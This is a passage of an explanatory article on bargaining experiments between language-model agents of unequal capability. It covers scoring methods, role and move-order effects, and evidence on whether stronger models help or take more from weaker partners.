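# Capability gaps between language-model agents in bargaining: how stronger models steer weaker partners and what it costs them

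## How AI agents bargain and how the results are scored

A landlord and a prospective tenant can each have an AI agent negotiate a lease for them. Each agent is a program that runs on a large language model, exchanges messages with the other side, and accepts or refuses offers for its principal, the person or firm it represents. The landlord's agent might run on a company's newest and largest model, and the tenant's on a cheap model from a few years ago. A difference in general ability between the agents is called a capability gap, and it may affect whether they reach an agreement and which principal gets the better terms.

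Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, reported that in simulated negotiations over rental agreements, stronger models seemed to help their weaker partners and do somewhat worse themselves as a result. Later experiments with newer models have more often found that the stronger agent takes the larger share, or that a model's bargaining style matters more than its strength. These outcomes already affect firms financially. Walmart, for example, uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*.

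### The set-up of an experiment

Most of the evidence comes from simulated negotiations played for points. Most later designs resemble the rental game that Davidson and colleagues built. Before the bargaining starts, each model receives a written prompt that assigns it a role (advisor to the landlord or to the tenant), lists the issues to settle, and includes a payoff table showing how many points each possible outcome brings. Neither agent sees the other's table. The rules forbid side payments, invented issues and offers that do not appear in the table, and an agreement counts only if it covers every issue.

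The agents then take turns. On each turn, an agent first writes a private note of at most 64 words, in which it works through its strategy and lists the terms it would accept on each issue. It then writes a public message to the other side, also of at most 64 words. The negotiation ends when both agents write the phrase "We agree on all issues", or after ten rounds. If they have not agreed by then, both score zero.

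Small choices in this procedure can change the results considerably. GPT-4 often failed to close a deal when the prompt did not show how many rounds remained. Its two copies would reach offers of $900 and $1,000, then move toward a midpoint in small steps, $925 and so on up to $942, until the rounds ran out. This is a sensible way to haggle if the talks have no end. Once the researchers displayed the round number, GPT-4's agreement rate rose by almost 50 percent.

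It can also be hard to tell whether two agents have reached a deal. Both may write the closing phrase while their offers are still far apart, or they may agree on every term and forget the phrase. Davidson and colleagues therefore counted a "soft" agreement when the terms in the two private notes matched, and a "hard" agreement when both agents had also written the phrase. When an agent ignored the required format, another language model extracted the offers from its text. Newer designs avoid most of these problems. The benchmark in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) keeps binding offers in a structured field separate from the free-text messages, so payoffs can be calculated from the offers without interpreting the messages.

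Scoring a failed negotiation as zero is a convention, and some games instead give each side an outside option, the payoff it can secure if the talks collapse. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this in cases adapted from business-school negotiation courses, and counts only what a deal adds to the outside option. If a deal is worth *u* to one side and its outside option is worth *b*, that side's surplus is *u* − *b*, and the surplus of the whole deal is the sum over both sides. In the rental game every entry in the table is zero or more, so no lease can leave a principal worse off than walking away. Such deals are possible in games with private price limits. In one from *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer will pay up to 60, so a sale at 35 would be individually irrational, since the seller would do better to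 keep the goods.

### Distributive, compatible and integrative issues

The rent in the game of Davidson and colleagues runs from $500 to $1,500 in steps of $100. A selection of the entries shows the pattern:

| Monthly rent | Landlord's points | Tenant's points |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0 | 10 |
| $700 | 2 | 8 |
| $900 | 4 | 6 |
| $1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| $1,100 | 6 | 4 |
| $1,300 | 8 | 2 |
| $1,500 | 10 | 0 |

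The two columns add up to ten in every row, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Rent is therefore a distributive issue, and a game about rent alone is zero-sum.

The length of the lease, by contrast, is a compatible issue, meaning that both sides want the same thing. Each scores 0 points for six months and 10 points for three years. Neither agent knows at the start that their preferences match. If they assume a conflict and meet in the middle, at 21 months, each gets 5 points instead of 10.

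A game is integrative when it has several issues and the two sides weight them differently. For example, the rent negotiation could include a second distributive issue, the number of days a year the tenant may sublet, from none (best for the landlord) to ten (best for the tenant). Suppose, with invented weights, that rent makes up 80 percent of the landlord's score and subletting 20 percent, and that the tenant's weights are the reverse. If the agents split both issues down the middle, each scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the landlord gets the top rent and the tenant gets all ten days, each scores 0.8. The even split therefore has a joint score of 1.0 out of a possible 1.6, a joint efficiency of about 63 percent. To find the better deal, an agent has to work out what the other side cares about and concede on issues that matter less to itself.

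Negotiation involves creating value, which raises the total, and claiming it, which changes how the total is divided. Zhu and colleagues score the two separately. A capability gap could affect either one. Two agents that miss a trade may still split a small total equally, and an agent that finds the trade may keep most of the gain.

### Agreement rate times agreed-only payoff

Most of the dispute about unequal agents turns on one piece of arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues report two payoffs for each model, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreed-only payoff is the average over negotiations that ended in a deal. The total payoff is the average over all negotiations, with failures counted as zero. It follows that

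total payoff ≈ agreement rate × agreed-only payoff.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, state the same identity in terms of expected utility, which equals the chance of a deal times the average utility given a deal. The identity holds exactly within a set of negotiations where failure is worth zero. Published figures match it only roughly, because researchers round and average across games. For instance, when Google's chat-bison bargained with itself over a single distributive issue, it reached a deal 35 percent of the time and scored 0.50 in those deals. The product is 0.175, and the reported total payoff is 0.18.

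Suppose the tenant's agent is weak and easily confused, and two landlord's agents each try to sign 100 leases with it. One insists on $1,100 and signs 50. The other settles for $900, keeps the talks on track, and signs 85. The numbers are invented, and the payoffs come from the table above.

| Landlord's agent | Agreement rate | Landlord's agreed-only payoff | Landlord's total payoff | Tenant's total payoff |
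|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds out for $1,100 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Settles for $900 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The second agent earns its principal more than the first because it closes more deals, though it takes only 40 percent of each deal where the first takes 60. Scoring only the signed leases would make it look like the worse negotiator. It also earns the tenant far more, so it does better than the tough agent but worse than its own opponent. Whether it "lost" depends on which of these comparisons is used. The result also depends heavily on how many extra deals a concession produces, which is the break-even question behind the argument over correcting a partner's errors.

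By the same arithmetic, this kind of generosity can do little for an agent when nearly every negotiation already ends in a deal. In the supply-contract negotiations that Liang and Xu ran between copies of the same model, the agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time, so closing every remaining case would justify giving up at most 1.1 percent of one's own share. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the leading models nearly always close a deal when one is possible, and differ in how much of the surplus they extract. Deal rates were lower in the *PieArena* contests between different models, from 78.9 percent for Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, so a weak enough partner's failures can still substantially reduce an agent's payoff.

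A high agreement rate is good only when a deal is worth making. Zhang and colleagues include cases in which the buyer's maximum price is below the seller's minimum, so any deal would hurt at least one of them. They count agreement in these cases as an error.

### Self-play and cross-play

The simplest experiment is self-play, in which a model negotiates with a copy of itself. In a zero-sum game, self-play cannot measure differences in bargaining strength. If the landlord's agent takes a share *s* of the points, the tenant's agent takes 1 − *s*. The same model plays both roles, so its average share is (*s* + 1 − *s*) / 2, which is one half for any value of *s*. Davidson and colleagues report an agreed-only payoff of 0.50 for every model in self-play over rent alone, and only the agreement rate varies between models.

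Self-play is more useful in games where the players can increase the total value they divide. Zhu and colleagues had each of 13 models negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself and measured joint efficiency. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.96 of the maximum and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.75, while pairs of business-school students averaged 0.87. These scores show how well a model cooperates with a partner that reasons as it does. They may overrate a model that cooperates so readily that others would exploit it, and underrate one that does poorly against itself but beats weaker opponents.

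Evidence on capability gaps has to come from cross-play, in which two different models negotiate. The order of play affects the results a great deal. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 trade two kinds of resources, with 60 games for each order. Among games that had a winner, GPT-4 won 76 percent when it went second, and Claude 2.1 won 72 percent when it went second. Testing only one order would have made whichever model went second look clearly stronger.

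Roles tilt the result too. In the game with a seller's cost of 40 and a buyer's limit of 60, the final price for most pairs of models fell below the midpoint of 50, so models did better as buyers than as sellers. Zhu and colleagues put a size on this tilt with a statistical model of the share that one side takes:

expected share of side 1 = logistic(θ₁ − θ₂ + γ*x* + φ).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the bargaining skills of the two models, φ is the advantage of side 1's role in that scenario, and γ is the effect of speaking first, with *x* equal to +1 if side 1 opens and −1 if it does not. The logistic function turns the sum into a share between 0 and 1, and a sum of zero gives an even split. In a negotiation over a contractor's price, an agent's role mattered about as much as the skill gap between GPT-5, the best model at that game, and the mid-ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash. The estimate for φ was 0.477,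 and GPT-5's skill lead was 0.460. Under the formula, the better role alone would turn an even split into about 62 to 38, and GPT-5's skill lead alone would turn it into about 61 to 39.

In that game, speaking first reduced the opener's share from an even split to about 46 percent. When Bianchi and colleagues had agents divide $100, the first player almost always came out ahead. Because the direction of the effect changes from game to game, no fixed correction will work. The remedy is to have each model play both roles and both move orders against each opponent, and to average the four arrangements. However, the average hides differences between roles, so a model that is a strong buyer and a poor seller will look ordinary.

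### What counts as a stronger model

Comparing unequal agents also requires a way to decide which one is stronger, and researchers have used several. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, ranked more than 30 models by their rating on LMArena, a public website. Visitors to the site type any request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one, as the LessWrong essay *what is lmarena actually measuring* explains. The Elo system, borrowed from chess, converts the votes into ratings and gives more credit for beating a strong rival. The rating is useful because it covers many models and doesn't depend on bargaining results. But it is based on which answers people prefer, and a model that writes answers people like may not be good at holding out on price.

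Liang and Xu sorted models into tiers within each company's range, with a flagship, a mid-tier model and a baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. OpenAI's three were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini. The tiers are much less useful for comparing models across companies than within one. Google's baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash, captured 98.7 percent of the available surplus in self-play, level with Alibaba's flagship and slightly ahead of OpenAI's. The tiers also combine several differences, since every baseline belongs to an earlier generation and two of the three cannot reason at length before answering.

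Varying a model's reasoning budget, the amount of text it may generate for itself before it replies, gives a cleaner comparison because the underlying model stays the same. However, it may be a weak test of strength in bargaining, since extra reasoning did not reliably improve bargaining results in the scaling experiments. Models with higher LMArena ratings did take a larger surplus from weaker partners.

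Davidson and colleagues relied on results from self-play, where the ranking depends on the metric. GPT-4 scored best for following instructions but near the bottom for agreement rate. Zhu and colleagues instead rank models by how well they bargain against others, but this makes "stronger models take more" true by definition. That ranking also depends on the game. Without extra planning aids, Claude Opus 4.5 came first of 13 models in negotiations over several issues but eleventh in haggling over a single price.

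Two experiments can reach different conclusions about the effect of strength because they define it differently or sample too narrow a range of models. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators and concluded that better models do not negotiate better. A comparison of four models of similar quality could easily miss a trend that shows up across thirty.

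## The view that a stronger model helps its weaker partner at its own cost

The idea that a stronger model helps a weaker one in bargaining comes mainly from one experiment on models that have since been retired. Davidson and colleagues started with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's chat-bison, Cohere's Command and Command Light, and Meta's LLaMA 2 models. To qualify, a model had to reach at least one deal in ten negotiations with itself over rent. The LLaMA 2 models failed because they lost track of which side they represented. The researchers also excluded Command Light from matches between different models after reading its transcripts. The remaining five negotiated with copies of themselves and with each other over one or two issues. Each model had at least 25 runs except GPT-4, which averaged just over 15 because it was expensive to use.

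Besides agreement rates and payoffs, the researchers scored how well each model followed instructions. One of these scores is the fraction of public messages that stayed within the 64-word limit. The table shows this fraction and the two kinds of agreement for both self-play and cross-play.

| Model | Messages within limit, self-play → cross-play | Soft agreement, self-play → cross-play | Hard agreement, self-play → cross-play |
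|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 → 0.81 | 0.28 → 0.42 | 0.19 → 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.78 → 0.72 | 0.46 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| chat-bison | 0.99 → 0.76 | 0.19 → 0.43 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| Command | 0.42 → 0.59 | 0.36 → 0.46 | 0.18 → 0.20 |
| Claude 2 | 0.09 → 0.41 | 0.61 → 0.50 | 0.26 → 0.21 |

Claude 2 and Command mostly failed to follow the limit in self-play, but they appear to follow it much better when paired with other models. GPT-4 and chat-bison appear to follow it less well than they did in self-play. Soft agreements became more common for every model except Claude 2. Davidson and colleagues wrote that the better models seemed to "nudge" the lesser ones upward "at the expense of their own performance", and that strong models might serve as "effective teachers" for weaker ones.

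The payoffs also seem to support this view. In competitive games, where the issues are purely distributive and the sides weight them alike, GPT-4 took 0.43 of the points in its deals with GPT-3.5, which took 0.57. Total payoffs in single-issue competitive games also shifted toward the weaker performers between self-play and cross-play. GPT-4's fell from 0.38 to 0.27 and Claude 2's from 0.44 to 0.29, while Command's rose from 0.05 to 0.23.

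The mechanism is plausible. If GPT-4 spends its 64 words restating what remains open and proposing a next step, a confused partner is more likely to reach a valid deal. GPT-4 then has fewer words left to argue over the rent, and it may settle for less so that the talks don't end with no deal and a score of zero. On this account, the weaker agent's principal gets a better result than its agent could have secured alone, and part of that gain comes from the stronger agent's principal.

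### Do the compliance scores show steering?

The researchers inferred the nudging from averages of format and length compliance, and did not count corrections, reminders or proposals in the messages. Those averages may have a simpler explanation.

The paper does not specify whether a model's cross-play score covers only its own messages or those of both agents in its games. If it covers both, the scores would converge even if no model changed its behavior. In self-play, GPT-4 kept to the message limit every time, and its four opponents averaged 57 percent. With no change in behavior, GPT-4's pooled cross-play score would be the average of the two, 79 percent, which is close to the published 81. The same calculation also comes close to the published scores for the other four models and for the private notes.

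| Model | Messages: pooled prediction | Messages: published | Notes: pooled prediction | Notes: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| chat-bison | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Command | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Claude 2 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Every prediction is within 0.05 of the published number. The predictions assume that each model met its four opponents equally often, which is only approximately true, so an exact match would be surprising.

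Nudging explains the change in notes less easily than the change in messages. An agent never sees its partner's notes, so GPT-4 could neither correct Claude 2's notes nor set an example with its own. Yet Claude 2's compliance on notes rose from 0.08 to 0.37, almost as large an increase as on messages. GPT-4 could have influenced the notes indirectly, since a model that has been reading short messages may write shorter notes. But pooling would be expected to produce an increase of about this size even without any influence.

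If instead the scores do cover only each model's own messages, imitation would produce the same averages as steering. Each agent read a transcript of the whole conversation before writing its next message, and language models tend to continue a text in its existing style. A verbose model facing a terse partner would drift toward shorter messages, and the terse partner would drift toward longer ones. Imitation would also explain why GPT-4's compliance fell. Deliberate teaching does not explain this well, because a teacher has no reason to start breaking the word limit.

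Imitation of this kind also occurs between unequal models. In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author, pairs of models solved mazes together. Each agent saw a map with about half the cells hidden, and both had to agree on every move. When OpenAI's o3 opened the conversation, it defined a full coordinate system and fixed the starting position. When the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its looser format and planned only a step or so ahead. GPT-4.1 mini also adopted conventions that o3 had introduced. A stronger model can therefore pass good habits to its partner without trying to correct it, and can also pick up the partner's bad habits.

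GPT-4's helpful messages may also not all have been responses to a partner's weakness. The prompt for every message instructed the agent to try to move the negotiation forward on at least one issue. GPT-4 followed instructions better than most of the other models, so it may have proposed next steps to every opponent, strong or weak.

In a smaller test, describing negotiators as more or less able had little apparent effect on how a model bargained. Davidson and colleagues told copies of GPT-3.5 that a negotiator was awful or an expert, and average payoffs stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in every combination, with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.09. Every negotiator was the same model, so the test could not show how an agent reacts to a partner that actually makes mistakes.

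### Did the stronger model pay?

Pooling compliance scores cannot fully explain the agreement rates. Averaged over the five models, soft agreement, where both sides converge on terms, rose from 38 percent in self-play to 46 percent in cross-play. Hard agreement, which also requires the closing phrase, rose only from 23 percent to 24, and it fell for both GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. If stronger models were steering weaker ones to valid deals, the improvement should also appear in the deals that both sides closed.

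GPT-4's losses also don't occur where we would expect if it were tutoring its partner. The table below gives its share of the points in competitive games that ended in a deal.

| GPT-4's opponent | GPT-4's share, soft agreements | GPT-4's share, hard agreements |
|---|---|---|
| chat-bison | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Claude 2 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Command | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

A model that gives up points to help its partner should lose most to the weakest partners, but GPT-4 took more than half the points from chat-bison, which had the worst average results of the five models. In hard agreements, GPT-4 lost only to GPT-3.5, the best negotiator in the experiment, as one would expect if general ability and bargaining skill are different things. GPT-3.5 did not give up points to a weaker partner either, taking 0.68 of the points from Command overall and 0.77 in hard agreements.

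The sample is also small. GPT-4's share of 0.43 against GPT-3.5 has a standard error of 0.06, which puts it just over one standard error below an even split. The share covers only the 44 percent of their competitive games that reached a soft agreement, and GPT-4 had fewer runs than the other models to begin with.

Roughly three quarters of the fall in GPT-4's total payoff came from failed negotiations rather than worse terms, so the fall is weaker evidence that conceding cost it than it appears. In single-issue competitive games, GPT-4 reached a deal 75 percent of the time with itself and 59 percent of the time with other models, and its average payoff when it reached a deal slipped from 0.50 to 0.46. Total payoff is roughly the deal rate times the payoff per deal, so if GPT-4 had closed fewer deals but kept an even share, its total would have been about 0.30. Worse terms account for the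 rest of the fall to 0.27.

The helping account predicts nearly the opposite. A strong agent that makes concessions to get agreement should close more deals on worse terms, but GPT-4 closed fewer in these games. Agreement rates depend on both models in a pair, so a model that reliably reaches deals with copies of itself will fail more often with partners that are worse at reaching them. GPT-4's cross-play rate of 59 percent is close to 61 percent, the midpoint between its self-play rate and the average self-play rate of its four opponents. Across all five models, agreement on this game ranged from 10 to 88 percent in self-play but only from 49 to 59 percent in cross-play.

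In two-issue competitive games, GPT-4 ended up no worse off. Its agreement rate rose from 0.35 to 0.42, its payoff in agreed games barely changed (0.50 to 0.49), and its total payoff rose from 0.18 to 0.22, though the standard errors (0.03 and 0.04) are too large to be confident of a gain. This is the only competitive setting where GPT-4 and its partners closed more deals together, as the helping account describes.

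On a compatible issue, such as the length of the lease, both sides want the same thing and score the same in any deal. When GPT-4 bargained over such issues with a copy of itself, it almost always discovered that they wanted the same thing, and it scored 0.99 in the deals it reached. With other models, it scored 0.87 in the deals it reached, and its total payoff fell from 0.57 to 0.43. Its partners did not gain the points it lost. The pair either settled on a shorter lease than both wanted or reached no deal.

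It is also unclear which models were the strong ones. Davidson and colleagues named GPT-4 and chat-bison as examples of the best performers in self-play. That ranking must be based on instruction-following, because chat-bison had the lowest agreement rate in self-play and GPT-4 the second lowest. Claude 2 ranked near the bottom for instruction-following but first for soft agreement. The experiment therefore shows Claude 2 receiving help if models are ranked by instruction-following, but losing ground to weaker partners if they are ranked by soft agreement.

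### Weaker partners in SOTOPIA

Davidson and colleagues cited a second experiment in support of the nudging account. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had pairs of models act out everyday social situations. They wrote 90 scenarios with GPT-4's help, such as selling a used car, sharing a blanket and persuading a friend to confess to something. Combining these with 40 invented characters gave 450 tasks. Each character had a private goal, and a conversation could run to 20 turns. GPT-4 then scored both sides on seven dimensions. Goal completion, scored from 0 to 10, is the closest of these to a negotiating payoff.

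The researchers paired GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-70b-chat and MPT-30b-chat in every combination. Averaged over partners, the goal scores were 7.62 for GPT-4, 6.45 for GPT-3.5, 5.38 for Llama and 4.10 for MPT. GPT-4 was both a contestant and the grader, which is an obvious weakness. But human raters, who did not grade MPT, ranked the other three models in the same order, and the goal scores GPT-4 gave the models had a correlation of 0.71 with the human scores.

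Zhou and colleagues found that a weaker partner tended to lower the other model's scores. In one case, GPT-4 and Llama-2 had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Llama-2 kept failing to answer GPT-4's question, even after GPT-4 pointed this out and tried to bring the conversation back, and both models failed the task.

The stronger model steered by trying to repair the exchange, and this is visible in the transcript rather than inferred from averages. It supports half of the view, that a capable model will sometimes try to fix a partner's failure without being told to. But the partner gained nothing, and GPT-4 lost a success the two would have shared. The researchers note that most of the scenarios are basically cooperative, and in a cooperative task a partner's confusion hurts both sides. The same thing happened to GPT-4 over the length of the lease.

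Zhou and colleagues also set GPT-4 against people, on 20 tasks they picked because GPT-4 found them difficult. GPT-4 scored 4.85 for goal completion, and the humans it faced scored 5.95. In one phone sale, GPT-4 was the buyer with a target price of $454 and opened the bidding at exactly $454, so haggling could only push the price above its target. A human buyer in the same scenario opened at $400. The choice of tasks exaggerates the gap, but the example still matters here because the people were not weak partners who needed guidance. If GPT-4 conceded to them as well, its concessions to GPT-3.5 may not have been attempts to help.

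Later work on the benchmark has been less informative about unequal pairs because it usually holds the partner fixed. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B model to choose a strategy before each reply, and tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the partner. Its goal score rose from 6.71 to 8.78, above the 8.19 that GPT-4o scored in the same test. The untrained model scored well below GPT-4o despite having it as a partner, so a strong partner did not by itself bring a weak model up to its own level. The test also shows that a small model trained to pursue goals in conversation can overtake a much larger one at that skill. These headline scores cover only one side of each conversation, so they do not show whether GPT-4o gained or lost from its partner's improvement.

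### Strong models as teachers

The better evidence that a strong model can teach a weak one comes from tasks without opposing interests. In the maze experiments of Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, a pair's score measures how much of the route to the goal it completed. GPT-4.1 mini and o3 together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In another test, o3 wrote only the opening message, and a second copy of the weak model then replaced it. That one message substantially improved the result, both for GPT-4.1 mini and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It supplied a shared way of naming the cells, after which the weaker model mostly had to follow instructions. It could not have contained the solution, because o3 saw only half the maze.

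Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weak models worked less well the longer they had already talked. The researchers suspect that o3 copied the style of the conversation so far. If the same holds in bargaining, a strong agent would help most by setting out the issues and the format for offers in its first message, and much less by repairing mistakes as they arise. The 2024 rental experiment averaged over who spoke first, so its results cannot show whether a strong agent had this effect when it spoke first.

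Even in the mazes, teaching did not fully make up for a weak partner. A strong model paired with a weak one from the same company did worse than two copies of the strong model, although it could veto any bad move. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares strong, weak and mixed pairs on the same task and finds that the weak agent's ability limits the whole team.

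The maze results also include a clear case of one model correcting another. Grok 3 mini, from xAI, proposed a correct move, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly objected and suggested going back. Grok 3 mini identified the confusion, restated the disputed part of the map and asked for agreement, and Gemini accepted that it had been wrong. Grok 3 mini lost nothing by correcting its partner, since both had to reach the same exit. A negotiator may lose points by pointing out its partner's mistake, and the maze results don't show whether models would still do so in that case.

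A newer experiment comes closer, because its agents have partly conflicting goals. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents shared a pool of resources, such as wood and stone, and each had a private list of projects it could build. They exchanged up to five messages each, then placed their orders simultaneously. If the orders together exceeded the supply, both got nothing for that round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds.

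Mixed pairs did well when the agents' goals clashed most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together obtained 79.8 percent of the best possible joint reward, against 63.7 and 68.2 percent when each played itself. GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash, the weakest of the three in self-play, reached 74.0 percent. When the goals were fully compatible, the weaker model lowered the score. GPT-5 mini reached 87.4 percent with Qwen 3.5 Flash and 94.0 percent with itself. The advantage under conflict fits the higher soft agreement that mixed pairs reached in the rental game. Yao and colleagues attribute the advantage to the models' different habits, which need not involve one model guiding the other. Joint reward also does not show which model, if either, gave up some of its own reward to achieve the improvement.

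One form of steering is a message in which one agent tells the other how much of a resource to take. These messages appeared in 12.9 percent of rounds, usually as the first message, before the agents had exchanged any information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44 percent of such proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32 percent and GPT-5 mini 21 percent, so the model that followed its partner's proposals most often was not the weakest. In opening rounds, following the proposal led to a poor allocation almost as often as to the best one.

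A proper test of the helping account would require reading negotiations between unequal models turn by turn and recording who corrected whom, whether the correction worked, and how each side's terms changed afterward. No such study has turned up, though one may exist. Yao and colleagues had a language model label each round for several behaviors, and it found recovery from a misunderstanding in 23.8 percent of rounds. But the label covers the whole round, so it does not record which agent made the repair. It was also the least reliable label, with agreement with human readers at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues sorted disagreements by model strength and found that strong and medium models ran into more of them than weak ones, but those agents were solving mazes rather than negotiating.

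Other turn-level work on bargaining has asked different questions. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents act on what they believe the other side values without reliably gaining on their own priorities. When one side knew the partner's preferences, the effect on the outcome was modest and often favored the partner. The final terms such a negotiator accepts could look generous whatever the strength of its opponent. *LLM Rationalis?* uses GPT-4.1 to label the strategy in every turn, and three human annotators who checked a sample agreed with each other fairly well (0.67 on a similar scale). Its unequal negotiators differ in bargaining power, not in model strength. The same method would work on unequal models, and a first attempt could use the transcripts that Davidson and colleagues published of all their negotiations.

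## The view that a stronger model takes more from a weaker one

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, provides the broadest evidence that stronger models take more from weaker ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models, which they compared by LMArena rating. They also varied how sharply the agents' interests clashed and how many agents took part, up to ten. As capability rose, the agents obtained more value together, and the stronger ones also took more from the weaker ones.

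The agents played three games. In item allocation, they divide goods that they may value differently. In treaty bargaining, they negotiate the terms of a treaty. In participatory budgeting, they choose which shared projects to fund and how to split the costs.

### Measuring a fair share

An agent can score more points than its partner without exploiting it, because an equal score is not always the fair result. One side may have a better outside option or value the goods more. Joie Zhang's Princeton thesis (April 2026), which describes the same project, therefore measures exploitation against a fair benchmark for each game.

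For item allocation and treaty bargaining, the benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal:

(*u*₁ − *b*₁) × (*u*₂ − *b*₂)

Here *u* is what the deal is worth to a side and *b* is its outside option. If a seller's cost is 40 and a buyer will pay up to 60, each side gains 10 at a price of 50, and the product is 100. At a price of 55, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 5, so the product is 75. The Nash solution for a single price is therefore the midpoint.

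When there are several issues, the product also favors deals that create more value. In the invented lease, for example, rent makes up 80 percent of the landlord's score and subletting 20 percent, and the tenant's weights are reversed. If the talks fail, both sides score zero.

| Deal | Landlord | Tenant | Product | Joint efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues split evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 63% |
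| Top rent, five subletting days | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 81% |
| Top rent, ten subletting days | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 100% |

The Nash solution is the top rent with ten subletting days, which gives each side a fair payoff of 0.8. If the landlord's agent wins the top rent but concedes only five days, the landlord's payoff rises by 0.1 to 0.9 and the tenant's falls by 0.4 to 0.4.

The same table shows how efficiency and exploitation can rise together. Suppose two weak agents would have split both issues evenly, but the landlord switches to a stronger agent that gets the top rent in exchange for five days of subletting. The lease's total value increases, but the tenant's score falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

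Participatory budgeting needs a different benchmark because everyone can benefit from the same project and the dispute is over who pays. The thesis uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which each participant pays in proportion to what the project is worth to them. For example, if a playground costs 100 and is worth 90 to one resident and 60 to another, the fair payments are 60 and 40. If the first resident's agent persuades the second resident to pay 55, it has exploited them, even though they still gain 5.

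### When stronger agents take more than a fair share

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that the change from fair to exploitative play happens within the capability range of current models. This may help explain why the 2024 rental experiment had such different results. GPT-4 and its contemporaries could have been below the level at which a stronger model starts to take more than its fair share. But the rental game differs from all three of these games, so the comparison is only suggestive.

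The advantage also depends on the game. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and treaty bargaining. In participatory budgeting, the agents had more trouble coordinating when money was scarce, which left less for a strong agent to take. The conference paper, however, reports that treaty bargaining absorbs capability gaps more stably than the other two games. Both findings could hold if "stably" means that outcomes change smoothly as the gap widens, not that the weaker side gets a fair share. The conference paper's finding therefore doesn't establish that a weak agent is safe in negotiations that resemble treaties.

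More competition, meaning more conflict between the agents' interests, lowered their total payoff, according to the thesis. According to another version of the paper's abstract, the effect of capability becomes non-monotone when competition is high, so a higher-rated model does not always do better than a lower-rated one.

Extra reasoning did not reliably improve bargaining results, so the principal with the weaker model can't count on closing the gap by paying for more reasoning.

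The thesis also includes preliminary games with more than two agents, where the advantage of stronger models persisted and sometimes grew. Zhang attributes this to coalitions and focal points, proposals that stand out enough for the other agents to settle on them. A weak agent may then have to deal with several others that have already agreed on terms.

Two other experiments partly support this view. *SidConArena* (2026) places agents in a multiplayer economy where they trade, bid in auctions and make investments that pay off later. In tournaments between different models, strong frontier models were better at exploiting favorable trades and competing for scarce assets. Performance in these tournaments was related to the returns that models earned with copies of themselves, but did not match them exactly. Liang and Xu found that joint efficiency in self-play rose from 91.0 percent for baseline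 models to 98.9 percent for flagships. This result concerns how much value the models create together, not how they divide it.

### What a weak agent costs in a purchase

Shares of points are hard to translate into money. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over real products instead. They collected the retail prices of 100 electronic devices, vehicles and properties, and had GPT-4o estimate their wholesale costs. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew its budget. The researchers told the agents never to sell below cost or buy above budget.

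They then sampled 50 products and gave the buyer five different budgets for each, from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget no acceptable deal exists, so the agents should walk away. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds.

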